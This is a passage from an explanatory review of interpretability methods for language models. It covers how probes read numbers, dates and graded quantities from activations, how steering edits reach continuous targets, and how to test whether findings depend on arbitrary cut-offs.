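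Cacioli presents this as settling a dispute with Zhu and colleagues, who concluded that models encode numbers linearly. But "linearly" referred to their linear probes, not to the spacing of the numbers. The probes predicted logarithms in all their experiments, so their results are also consistent with a logarithmic scale.

*Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that the choice of method can hide the spacing between numbers. Principal component analysis showed larger numbers lying closer together, but partial least squares, which picks directions by their covariance with the target, did not show this consistently.

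Bounded quantities raise a similar choice. A linear probe for a probability can predict impossible values such as 1.1 or −0.2. Researchers can avoid this by predicting the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), but these are infinite at 0 and 1. Miao and Ungar measured accuracy over 50 attempts, so questions that a model always got right would have no finite target. A common remedy is to add half an attempt to both the right and wrong counts. Going from 49 to 50 correct answers then moves the target by 1.12, while going from 25 to 26 moves it by 0.08. Training would therefore put more weight on separating two nearly perfect questions than two middling ones, because the gap between their targets is about 14 times as large, even though chance alone could easily produce either difference.

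### Few values in many dimensions

Ridge probes in Cacioli's study had an R² of 1.0 in every layer, so R² could not be used to choose between layers. The study had only 26 different numbers, and each activation had 4,096 entries. With so many weights, a probe can fit almost any 26 targets, including the same numbers in shuffled order. Testing on new sentences would not solve this if they contained numbers from the training set, so the probe has to be tested on numbers it has not seen.

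Some quantities, such as days of the week, have too few values even for that. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained probes on six days and tested them on the remaining one. Their best probe got six of the seven days right in each model. It always failed on Monday, the first item in the list. When they reversed the list, it failed on Sunday, which then came first, so the error probably came from the probe rather than the models.

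Testing a probe on many values isn't enough to show that training produced the representation. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two coordinates through an untrained network with random weights. Linear probes recovered both coordinates almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. The reverse prediction, from the coordinates to the activations, had an R² of about 0.2 for the random network and 0.99 for one trained with a strong penalty on large weights. A faithful representation could also have a low reverse R² if it followed a curved path through the activations. For a probe on a language model, the same model before training would be a useful comparison.

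### Digits on a circle

A linear probe can also miss a quantity that the model represents precisely. Suppose that a model represents a digit d from 0 to 9 as a point on a circle, with the two coordinates

cos(2πd/10) and sin(2πd/10)

The digits are then spaced like the hours on a clock, with 9 next to 0. The angle identifies every digit, but the best linear probe makes these predictions:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
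|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

If a model places the digits 0 to 9 in order, evenly spaced around a circle, a linear regression probe for the digit has an R² of 0.63. It can't tell 0 from 4 or 5 from 9, because points with the same prediction lie on a straight line, and a straight line can cross a circle twice. If the model put the hundreds, tens and units of a number from 0 to 999 on three such circles, a linear probe for the whole number would also have an R² of 0.63, with a typical error of about 175, while a probe that read the three angles would make no errors.

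Two-bin probes would not reveal the circle. A straight line can separate the digits above any cut-off from those below it, so a probe trained for that cut-off would have a perfect AUROC. The difference in means turns by 144°, close to a reversal, as the cut-off moves from just above 0 to just below 9, but the cut-off would seem irrelevant from AUROC alone.

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) found evidence that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent each digit of a number on its own circle. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, which suggests a wrong digit rather than a slightly wrong total. They trained a circular probe for each digit on 1,800 numbers and tested the probes on 200 others. The probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. In most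 other bases, accuracy was at most about 20%, and a probe that used a single circle for the whole value was right less than 1% of the time. Linear probes for the separate digits showed a similar pattern but were less accurate, so part of the gain came from splitting the number into digits.

Models can represent overall size as well as digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted activations for the numbers 0 to 99 in three models with a generalised helix:

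h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first entry is a straight line, each pair of cosine and sine traces a circle, and C is a matrix of fitted weights. To test the line alone, they fitted one to GPT-J's activations, with an R² of 0.997. Adding two numbers along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, whereas GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. For numbers from 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6. The sum of two such estimates has a typical error of about 2.2, so it would round to the right whole number only about 18% of the time.

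Later probes combined sines and cosines of several periods. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) applied such a probe to embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before its first layer. The probe identified numbers it had not seen in training with near-perfect accuracy in most models, and consistently beat linear regression on both raw and logarithmic scales. It did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings showed little of the wave pattern, even though that model made errors on fewer than 0.4% of addition and subtraction problems. A circular probe can therefore also miss a usable representation. Štefánik and colleagues extended the method to activations from ordinary text, where accuracy exceeded 90% in most layers and models.

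Finding a periodic pattern doesn't guarantee that a probe can recover the digits. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer and an LSTM on the same text. Both had patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and the period-10 pattern was stronger in the LSTM. But a linear classifier for the last digit reached a kappa of 0.85 on the transformer's embeddings and did no better than chance on the LSTM's, where other variation between numbers with the same last digit obscured the pattern.

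## Can a model be steered along a scale without making two groups?

A regression probe predicts a number from an activation. A researcher can also choose a different number and change the activation until the probe predicts it, without classing any case as "high" or "low". Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) describe such a method in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* and test it on a preference that varies by degree across English verbs.

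### The smallest edit that reaches a target

Zhou and colleagues first use principal component analysis to reduce each activation from thousands of entries to a few dozen coordinates. They rescale each coordinate to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fit a regression that predicts the quantity from the rescaled coordinates z:

ŷ = β₀ + β · z

To move the prediction from ŷ to a chosen target y*, they change the coordinates by

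Δz = (y* − ŷ) / ‖β‖² × β

This is the shortest of the many changes that would bring the prediction to y*. Reversing the rescaling and the component analysis then gives a full-length activation to put back into the model.

Suppose a regression on two coordinates predicts a speed of 40 + 12z₁ + 5z₂ km/h. A car at z = (−0.5, 0.4) has a predicted speed of 36 km/h, and the researcher wants to raise it to 62. Since ‖β‖² is 144 + 25 = 169, the shortest edit is 26/169 × (12, 5) = (1.85, 0.77), with length 2. Changing only the first coordinate would take an edit of length 2.17, and changing only the second would take 5.2. A car with a predicted speed of 55 km/h would need an edit only about a quarter as long to reach 62. A steering vector with a fixed strength would move both cars equally far.

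Zhou and colleagues use beta regression for quantities between 0 and 1. It fits a transformed scale, usually the log-odds, and they apply the edit formula to the transformed values. On the log-odds scale, moving a prediction from 0.9 to 0.99 takes a larger edit than moving it from 0.3 to 0.7. A researcher also can't use 0 or 1 as a target and has to choose values just short of them.

### Rewriting a verb's preference

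English speakers can say "I gave her a book" or "I gave a book to her", and verbs differ in how strongly they favour one structure over the other. Zhou and colleagues measured this verb bias on a scale from 0 to 1, as the probability a language model gives to the "to her" version divided by the total for both versions. They used it to study priming, the tendency to repeat a sentence structure one has just encountered.

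In one experiment, researchers showed Llama-2-13B a series of sentences that shared a verb and a structure, and recorded the activation at the verb of the last sentence. They averaged the activations from ten such series to make each vector, and made 50 vectors for each combination of 22 verbs and two structures, or 2,200 in total. They then added one vector at a time at the verb of a new sentence shown without context. From layer 15 onwards, vectors from "to her" sentences made the model favour that structure for every verb, and vectors from the other structure made it favour the other one.

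Next, they edited the verb bias in the vectors. They kept 50 principal components, fitted a beta regression to all 2,200 vectors and changed the five components with the largest coefficients. Editing one component or all 50 instead made no significant difference. For each verb, they compared its original bias with the preference that its edited vectors produced in new sentences.

| Condition | Bias written into the vector | Slope of the model's preference against the verb's original bias |
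|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | b | Positive |
| Flipped | 1 − b | Negative |
| Fully biased towards "to her" | 1 | Nearly flat |
| Fully biased towards "her a book" | 0 | Nearly flat |

This pattern is expected if the model uses the edited direction. A fixed steering vector probably couldn't have produced the flipped result, because it would push every verb the same way and leave their order mostly unchanged. But Zhou and colleagues report the signs of the slopes and not their sizes, so it is unclear how completely the edit reversed the relationship.

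The 2,200 vectors had only 22 different values of verb bias, so the regression could simply have learned to recognise each verb. Zhou and colleagues therefore also fitted it on 21 verbs, predicted the bias of the remaining one, and repeated this for every verb. The rank correlation between predicted and true bias reached about 0.8 around layer 10, so the probe found something that verbs share. The correlation was weak in the first eight layers, yet edits at layer 5 already changed the model's preferences. Those early edits may have altered features of particular verbs instead of a general scale. Editing each verb with a regression fitted only to the others would test this.

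The study doesn't compare its edit with one based on the difference in means between high-bias and low-bias verbs. It therefore shows that steering along a scale can work without groups, but not that it works better than steering with groups.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the quantity varies linearly within a few components, so it may miss a quantity that follows a curve or lies in the components they dropped. They also acknowledge that they recorded activations only at the verb, although some of the relevant information may appear later in the sentence.

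The vectors also failed to reproduce one feature of priming. When a model reads the example sentences themselves, a structure that is surprising for its verb has a stronger effect than an expected one. That would give the unchanged condition a negative slope, but the slope was positive. Zhou and colleagues edited a second continuous quantity, the mismatch between a verb's bias and the structure it appeared in, and from layer 15 the edits had the predicted effects. They advise caution because this quantity partly reflects which structure was used. Its rank correlation on held-out verbs peaked at 0.91. If that figure covers both structures together, a probe that detected only the structure would reach about 0.75.

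### Steering with preferences over gambles

An earlier study, *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025), used regression coefficients directly as a steering vector. The researchers asked Gemma-2-9B to choose between two gambles, each with its own chances of paying $0, $50 or $100. After each choice, a new random gamble replaced the rejected one, for 3,000 choices in all. If the model chooses in proportion to its preferences, picking a gamble it prefers twice as strongly two thirds of the time, then over a long run each gamble appears in proportion to the model's preference for it. Smoothing the record of choices gave a continuous preference score for every possible gamble.

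Zhu and colleagues then recorded activations while the model judged how appealing each gamble was. They regressed the preference scores on these activations using Lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to zero. They rescaled the coefficients to length 1 and used them as the steering vector. For comparison, they built a second vector from the difference between activations for 20 risk words, such as "danger" and "gamble", and 19 safety words, such as "certainty" and "shelter".

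Zhu and colleagues tested both vectors on four choices between a risky and a certain outcome, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 or a sure $3,000. Adding the regression vector made the model choose the risky option more often, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. The word vector had little effect. They picked the best layer for each vector using these same four choices, so the effects on new choices may be smaller.

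This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using continuous scores instead of two groups, because almost everything else differed too. The continuous-score vector came from a regression on descriptions of gambles, which were also what the test used, while the two-group vector came from a difference in means between single words. The preference score may also reflect how good a gamble is, at least in part, rather than attitude to risk, since a higher chance of $100 and a lower chance of nothing is better for cautious and bold players alike.

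In a control condition, Zhu and colleagues also asked the model how much it would pay to play each gamble and repeated the regression with these prices in place of the preference scores. The gambles, activations and type of regression were the same, but the resulting vector was different. At layer 1 the two vectors had a correlation of −0.63, so they pointed in largely opposite directions, and at layer 41 the correlation was 0.64.

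Avoiding groups did not guarantee better steering. Both regression vectors steered the four choices. In a second task, the model rated the riskiness of 150 real activities from 1 to 7, and the vector from repeated choices did best at both raising and lowering these ratings. The vector from prices did better than the word vector when added but worse when subtracted, and in the smaller Gemma-2-2B it did worse both ways. The vectors could not be compared on choices in Gemma-2-2B because that model always chose the risky option in the four gambles.

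A clean test would use the same gambles, activations and preference scores throughout. A researcher could run Lasso on the scores, then on high-or-low labels made from them at several cut-offs. The researcher would scale all the vectors to the same length, choose the layer and strength on one set of choices, and compare the vectors on another. Repeating this on random halves of the gambles would show how much of any difference is due to chance. Comparing Lasso on the scores with a difference in means would not be enough, since that changes the method as well as the labels.

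### Reading a quantity and changing it

Regression weights can make a poor steering vector even when they predict perfectly. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is speed plus turning, and the second is turning alone, which is unrelated to speed. Subtracting the second entry from the first cancels out the turning and leaves exactly the speed, so a regression learns the weights (1, −1). Steering with these weights would change the second entry as much as the first, even though the second contains no information about speed.

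The covariance of the activation with speed is (1, 0), because only the first entry changes as speed rises. For each direction, the table shows the shortest edit along it that raises the predicted speed by 1.

| Change to the activation | Predicted speed | Turning |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.5), along the weights | +1 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0), along the covariance | +1 | 0 |

The probe gives the same prediction after either edit, but the edit along the weights also reduces the amount of turning represented in the activation that the rest of the model receives. Weights are suited to reading a quantity from an activation, while the covariance is closer to what steering needs because it shows how activations change with the quantity.

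*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explained this difference to brain researchers, who often took a large weight as a sign that a brain region was involved in a task. In one of its examples, the average signal differs between two conditions in the first of two channels but not in the second. The best classifier still gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Using both channels raises the correlation with the condition from 0.83 to 0.92, because the second channel helps cancel noise in the first.

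Haufe and colleagues also show how to convert one direction into the other. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations h and w is the probe's weights, the activations change along Σw. For least squares, w is Σ⁻¹Cov(h, y), so Σw equals Cov(h, y). In the example above, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0). The two directions are the same if the entries of h are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is unlikely in a real model.

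The rescaling step in Zhou and colleagues' method affects the direction of the edit. With least squares, each component's coefficient after rescaling is the component's covariance with the quantity, divided by the component's standard deviation. Undoing the rescaling multiplies the edit by that standard deviation, which leaves the covariance. An edit that uses all the components they keep therefore moves the activation along the covariance direction within those components, not along the probe's weights. Beta regression should give a similar but not identical direction. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, steered with the probe's weights.

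### An average over every cut-off

The covariance with a continuous quantity is closely related to the difference in means. For a quantity T between 0 and some maximum M, let y(c) be 1 when T is above c and 0 otherwise. Adding up y(c) over all values of c gives back T, so

Cov(h, T) = ∫ Cov(h, y(c)) dc = ∫ p(c)(1 − p(c)) v(c) dc, taken from 0 to M

where p(c) is the share of cases above c and v(c) is the difference in means for a cut-off at c. The second step uses the identity from the section on directions. The covariance direction is thus a weighted average of the difference-in-means vectors for every possible cut-off, with the most weight on cut-offs near the median. A researcher who uses it doesn't have to pick one.

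The measurement scale still affects the average, because it determines how far apart the cut-offs lie. In the earlier example of ten road users, one entry of the activation rose with speed and the other marked cars. A median split gave a direction 32.3° from pure speed. The covariance with speed gives a direction 25.5° from it, and the covariance with log speed gives one 27.8° from it.

None of these directions isolates speed, because the faster road users in the sample are also more likely to be cars. Regression weights would isolate it, because the first entry alone determines speed and the second would get zero weight. The covariance direction leaves out properties that are unrelated to speed in the sample, such as turning in the previous example, but it picks up properties that rise or fall with speed.

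A researcher who has measured the second property can correct for it by predicting the activations from speed and vehicle type together. The speed coefficients then measure how activations change with speed among road users of the same type. For the ten road users, this gives exactly the pure speed direction. Balancing the sample would also work, but the researcher would have to find fast bicycles and slow cars.

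### Which direction steers better?

Most direct comparisons use concepts with two labels, for which the covariance direction and the difference in means are the same. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (*Navigating Neural Space*, 2022) inserted features such as a printed timestamp into images, so they could measure the true direction by comparing activations for the same image with and without the feature. In the three image sets they tested on the VGG16 network, the covariance direction was closer than the classifier weights to the true direction in every layer, though the classifier weights separated the two groups better.

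Pahde and colleagues then retrained networks to stop relying on the timestamp when identifying skin cancer. In VGG16, the covariance direction reduced the timestamp's share of the evidence from 62% to 26%, while classifier weights of any kind reduced it to 54% at best. In ResNet18, every method reduced it from 30% to 28% or 29%.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a range of directions in language models, between classifier weights and the difference in means. Each direction is (Σ + λI)⁻¹v, where v is the difference in means, Σ is the covariance within the groups, and a larger λ moves the direction towards v. As its penalty grows, a ridge probe on 0/1 labels passes through the same directions. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, so that no direction could do better just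 because it was applied more strongly.

In all three models, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best probing direction was. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But for truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, directions between the two extremes steered 27 to 56% better than the difference in means. That advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker found and tested the directions on the same kind of text.

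The distinction doesn't always matter in practice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic weights with differences in means for compassion and honesty in a Llama and a Qwen model. It reports that their average cosine similarity was 0.94 to 0.99 in three of the four cases and 0.80 for honesty in Qwen, where the groups overlapped more.

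Probe weights also tend to vary more with the sample than the difference in means does. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes training probes five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time. For the least similar pair of the five, the median cosine similarity was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the difference in means.

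For a continuous quantity, the best evidence comes from the ridge probes for birth year. Emneby and colleagues copied the part of one person's activation along the probe's direction into another person's activation. They checked whether Llama-2-7B's prediction moved to the first person's decade of birth. Without copying, the average squared error was 13.7 (in decades squared). Copying along the least-squares direction left it at 13.7, and copying along the best ridge direction cut it to 7.1. A direction they trained specifically to change the output cut it to 6.4, and the ridge direction was only 26° away from that direction.

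However, steering became worse again when the ridge penalty rose past its best value and the direction moved closer to the pure covariance. A chance covariance between activations and birth year may explain this. Activations had a variance of 25,570 along their first principal component, compared with 3.83 along the best ridge direction. With 8,000 names, a component that varies so much would typically have a covariance with birth year of about 1.8 by chance alone, while the largest covariance possible along the ridge direction is only about 2.0. A moderate penalty reduces the influence of the first component without giving much weight to components that hardly vary.

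Predictive accuracy is an unreliable guide to which penalty will steer best. In a second test by Emneby and colleagues, on a small transformer, the least-squares probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's squared error on held-out data, but steering with it had almost no effect on the output. They recommend trying several penalties and choosing the one that steers best. They chose and tested their own penalty on the same data, so a study that follows this advice should reserve some cases for a final test.

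A researcher doesn't have to use one direction for both jobs. The weights w can measure how far a case is from the target, and a different direction a can move it there:

h′ = h + (y* − ŷ) / (w · a) × a

In the example with turning, w is (1, −1) and a is (1, 0), so the edit changes the speed by exactly the amount needed and does not change the turning.

In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) similarly used one vector to set the steering strength from each activation and another to steer. They trained the first vector on examples of the desired output, usually only ten, instead of fitting it to a measured quantity. Averaged over 11 tasks, this adjustable strength beat a fixed one in all four models, whether the steering direction came from a difference in means, a logistic probe or a third type of probe. On several tasks, even a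 random direction steered the model when the strength was adjustable, although random directions generally did worse than those from probes. Part of the benefit of editing each case towards its own target may therefore come from the adjustable strength, which a researcher could also use with a vector made from two groups.

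## How can a study show that its finding does not rest on its cut-offs?

Most published checks of cut-offs changed one or two settings in a single model, and some reported no figures. A fuller test takes little extra work, because a researcher who has saved the activations can relabel them as often as necessary. The length of a model's answers is a convenient concept to test, because counting words requires no judge and the effect of steering towards longer answers is easy to measure.

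### A sweep for one concept

Suppose a researcher gives an open model 5,000 questions, saves the activation at the end of each question and counts the words in each answer. The researcher sets aside 1,000 questions for testing, splits the other 4,000 into two halves, and then takes these steps:

1. Choose the main cut-off, here the median word count, and record the choice and the reason for it before seeing any results.
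2. List the other ways of labelling the answers. A reasonable list has eight more single cut-offs (every tenth percentile from the 10th to the 90th, apart from the median), four pairs of extreme groups (the top and bottom 10, 20, 30 and 40%), the four pairs of neighbouring fifths, and divisions into 3, 5 and 10 bins. With the median, that makes 20.
3. Draw the same number of cases each time, such as 200 per group, or 400 in total when there are more than two bins.
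4. Compute a direction from each set of labels and scale it to length 1.
5. Score every direction on all 1,000 test questions, using the rank correlation between its output and the actual word count.
6. Tabulate the cosine similarities between the directions, then steer with each one at the same strengths and plot the average answer length against strength.

With more than two bins, the researcher can use the covariance of the activations with the bin number. For two bins, this covariance points in the same direction as the difference in means, so the method stays the same throughout the sweep.

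The third step matters because small samples give unstable directions. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied directions that separate examples of a concept from random examples. They proved that the variance of such a direction falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and confirmed this on images, text and tabular data. They held the concept examples fixed, so their result leaves out the error from sampling that group. In a cut-off sweep both groups change, and a large "low" group cannot make up for having only 20 cases in the "high" group.

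Scaling the directions removes differences in length that have nothing to do with the concept. For some probes, the length has no meaning. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trained logistic probes without a penalty for 148 concepts, each on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. For every concept, a probe could separate the training images perfectly. When a probe can do this, lengthening its weight vector always reduces the loss, so the length depends on when training stops.

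The test set keeps its raw word counts and its mid-range examples. If the test labels changed with the training labels, even identical probes could get different scores, as happened when one probe's AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.92. Researchers can still report an AUROC if they use the same test cut-off for every probe.

Even with equal samples, the directions will differ somewhat by chance. The researcher can measure how much by comparing directions computed from separate halves of the training data, as with the probes for ordered levels.

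### Three patterns

The table gives invented results for three imaginary models. Each cosine similarity compares a direction from one half of the training data with the median-split direction from the other half. If the directions differed only by chance, the similarities would be about 0.90 for neighbouring fifths and 0.95 to 0.97 for the other groups. The score is the rank correlation on the 1,000 test questions.

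| Groups compared | Model A: cosine | Model A: score | Model B: cosine | Model B: score | Model C: cosine | Model C: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half and top half | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Bottom fifth and the rest | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.70 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| The rest and top fifth | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Bottom fifth and top fifth | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
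| Two lowest fifths | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.68 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Two highest fifths | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

In model A, the scores and the directions are stable. The similarities are as high as they can be given the noise, and neighbouring fifths give nearly the same direction as the extremes. The steering curves should also be nearly the same. If unsteered answers average 120 words, steering at a given strength might raise the average to between 158 and 163 words with any of the vectors. The researcher could then claim that answer length has one direction in this model and that the cut-offs had little influence on it.

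Model B's scores are stable across cut-offs, but its directions change. After correction for noise, the direction from the two lowest fifths is about 30° from the main one. Its similarity to the direction from the two highest fifths is 0.43, whereas it would be 0.86 if the two differed only because of noise. The activations clearly contain information about answer length, but the results don't support the claim that length has a single direction. The average activation may follow a curve as length increases, or a second property, such as whether the question asks for a list, may become more common at one end of the range. A steering vector from the two lowest fifths might lengthen short answers and hardly affect long ones, so the researcher should plot its effects on short, middling and long answers separately. The median split and the extreme fifths alone would not have shown that the direction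 changes.

Model C shows a correlation at only one cut-off. With 1,000 test questions, a rank correlation of 0.08 has a p-value of about 0.01, and a researcher who had searched for the best cut-off could report it as a finding. Moving the cut-off from the 80th to the 75th percentile changes the labels of only 5% of the answers, so a real relationship should not disappear after that change. Chance can produce such a result: if 20 directions had no relation to length and their results were independent, at least one would reach p < 0.05 in 64% of studies. The researcher should repeat the test on new cases with the same cut-off, and if the correlation disappears, it was probably due to chance.

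A real break in the representation would produce different results from model C's. If activations changed only at 100 words, comparing groups on opposite sides of 100 words would always reveal the direction, and comparing groups on the same side would reveal nothing. The driving model's speed vectors are closer to this pattern, since they worked only when one group included the slow cases.

Summarizing a steering curve with a single number can mislead. The slope of a fitted line can hide the fact that the curve rises and then falls. The share of inputs that steering moves the wrong way can be noisy if many inputs barely respond, because tiny changes then determine whether those inputs are counted. Wenkmann and Garreau similarly found that a score counting how many inputs respond positively to a direction can keep varying between samples even after the direction itself has settled.

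### A stable direction can still be the wrong one

A probe that detects a property accompanying the concept, rather than the concept itself, can still score well at every cut-off in a sweep. *Probing the Probes* shows how much such properties can contribute to a probe's accuracy. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues studied ResNet50, an image classifier, and concepts such as "horse", "car" and "building". For each concept, they first trained an ordinary probe. They then collected images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing the concept, and trained a second probe to separate those images from other images without the concept.

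None of the second probe's "horse" examples contained a horse, yet probes trained this way identified the real concepts with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The two probes' directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Some of the shared features may loosely belong to the concept. For example, an image wrongly classified as a horse might show another four-legged animal.

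In a more direct test, they kept the objects in the test images but replaced the backgrounds with random ones. This table shows the accuracy of three kinds of probe, where guessing would give 50%.

| Probe | Original images | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic classifier | 83% | 55% |
| Difference in means | 80% | 54% |
| Probe trained to match the object's outline | 63% | 59% |

The edited images may look unnatural to the network, which could lower any probe's accuracy. But the probe trained on outlines lost only 4 points, so the first two probes probably depended heavily on backgrounds. More training data improved the ordinary classifier but not the difference in means. An average gives each image the same weight, so one image of a horse on a beach has little effect among 99 of horses in fields.

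These concepts are objects that an image either contains or lacks, so the size of the effect may differ for continuous quantities, but the same kind of check is possible. For answer length, the researcher could build a test set in which requests for lists and requests for explanations have the same distribution of word counts. A direction that mostly detects lists would do much worse on this test set than on the ordinary one, even if it had been perfectly stable across all 20 sets of labels.

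### Reporting every defensible choice

Cut-offs are only one of the choices in such a study. With 20 sets of labels, three layers, two token positions and two types of probe, there are 240 ways to analyse the same data. Psychologists have developed methods for reporting all of them, such as multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every defensible combination of choices and report the whole distribution of results.

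A specification curve is one way to display and test that distribution. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) call each complete set of choices a specification. The analysis includes the specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and do not duplicate one another. The results are plotted from lowest to highest, with the choices behind each one marked underneath, so readers can see which choices produce high or low results.

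They applied the method to a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data, varying which storms to exclude, how to measure femininity and which other factors to include. Most estimates had the predicted sign, but only 37 were statistically significant.

Counting significant results is not enough, because all the analyses use the same storms and their results tend to be significant or not significant together. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times, which removed any real effect, and repeated all 1,728 analyses after each shuffle. At least 37 results were significant in 425 of the shuffled data sets, which gives a joint p-value of 0.85, so the original 37 were no evidence for the claim. The evidence was much stronger for a second claim, that job applicants with distinctively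 Black names receive fewer calls from employers. The effect was significant in 85 of 90 analyses, and the joint p-value was below 0.002.

The same test suits model C. The researcher would shuffle the word counts among the questions, repeat the whole sweep and record the highest score, and do this several hundred times. If many shuffled data sets produced a score of 0.08 or more, chance would be enough to explain the score at the top-fifth cut-off. However, the test only shows whether there is any relationship. Model B would pass it easily, so the researcher would still need the cosine similarities to find out whether the direction rotates.

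Simonsohn and colleagues accept that experts will draw up different lists of analyses to include and that no list is complete. In *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) add that two defensible choices may answer different questions, so they recommend checking whether the alternatives are interchangeable for the study's purpose. For example, the share of correct answers in a memory test measures overall accuracy, while another common score corrects for a tendency to answer "yes".

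Whether two cut-offs are interchangeable can depend on what a study is measuring. For example, a study can use both the median and the 90th percentile to test whether the direction is stable, but the AUROCs at those two cut-offs measure performance on different tasks.

The number of analyses that agree can also mislead. Short and colleagues warn that similar analyses can create a false impression of robustness, and that the share of analyses giving a result is not the probability that the result is true. Forty cut-offs between the 45th and 55th percentiles would nearly always agree, because any two of them label at least 90% of cases the same way. A researcher should therefore report how much the labels changed as well as how much the results did. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which concerns language models' errors in medicine, reports overlaps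 of at least 0.81 when the cut-offs moved. If that figure compares the labelled cases, it partly reflects how little the labels changed.

Short and colleagues recommend recording the list in advance, which prevents researchers from dropping analyses after seeing the results. Recording it does not make the main cut-off correct, so the sweep is still necessary.

No published study appears to have swept cut-offs across several concepts and several models. The closest large test in interpretability concerns circuits, the parts of a network thought to produce a behaviour. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran 15,840 analyses of how GPT-2 small works out which of two people in a sentence receives something, using six methods for finding circuits (a seventh failed to run). Mahale wrote an abstract for each possible outcome before starting. Each circuit led to a statement about whether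 the behaviour depended on early, middle or late layers and whether the circuit was small, medium or large. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late ones.

Changing the cut-offs for circuit size had little effect on the disagreement. It stayed between 70 and 77% when Mahale halved the cut-offs, doubled them, or replaced them with equal thirds or tenths. Leaving size out of the statement reduced the disagreement to 57%. Of the seven choices that Mahale varied, the measure used to evaluate circuits mattered most, and fixing it lowered the disagreement to 59%. A sweep limited to the size cut-offs would therefore have missed the main source of instability. The study covers one model and one task.

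More than half of these 15,840 analyses produced no circuit that met the required score. The failures were uneven across the four evaluation measures, so one measure accounted for 52% of the remaining results instead of the planned 25%. A cut-off sweep can also lose analyses if extreme bins contain too few cases. A study should include the failed analyses in its results table and give the number of cases in each bin, because omitting the failures would make the remaining cut-offs look more representative than they are.
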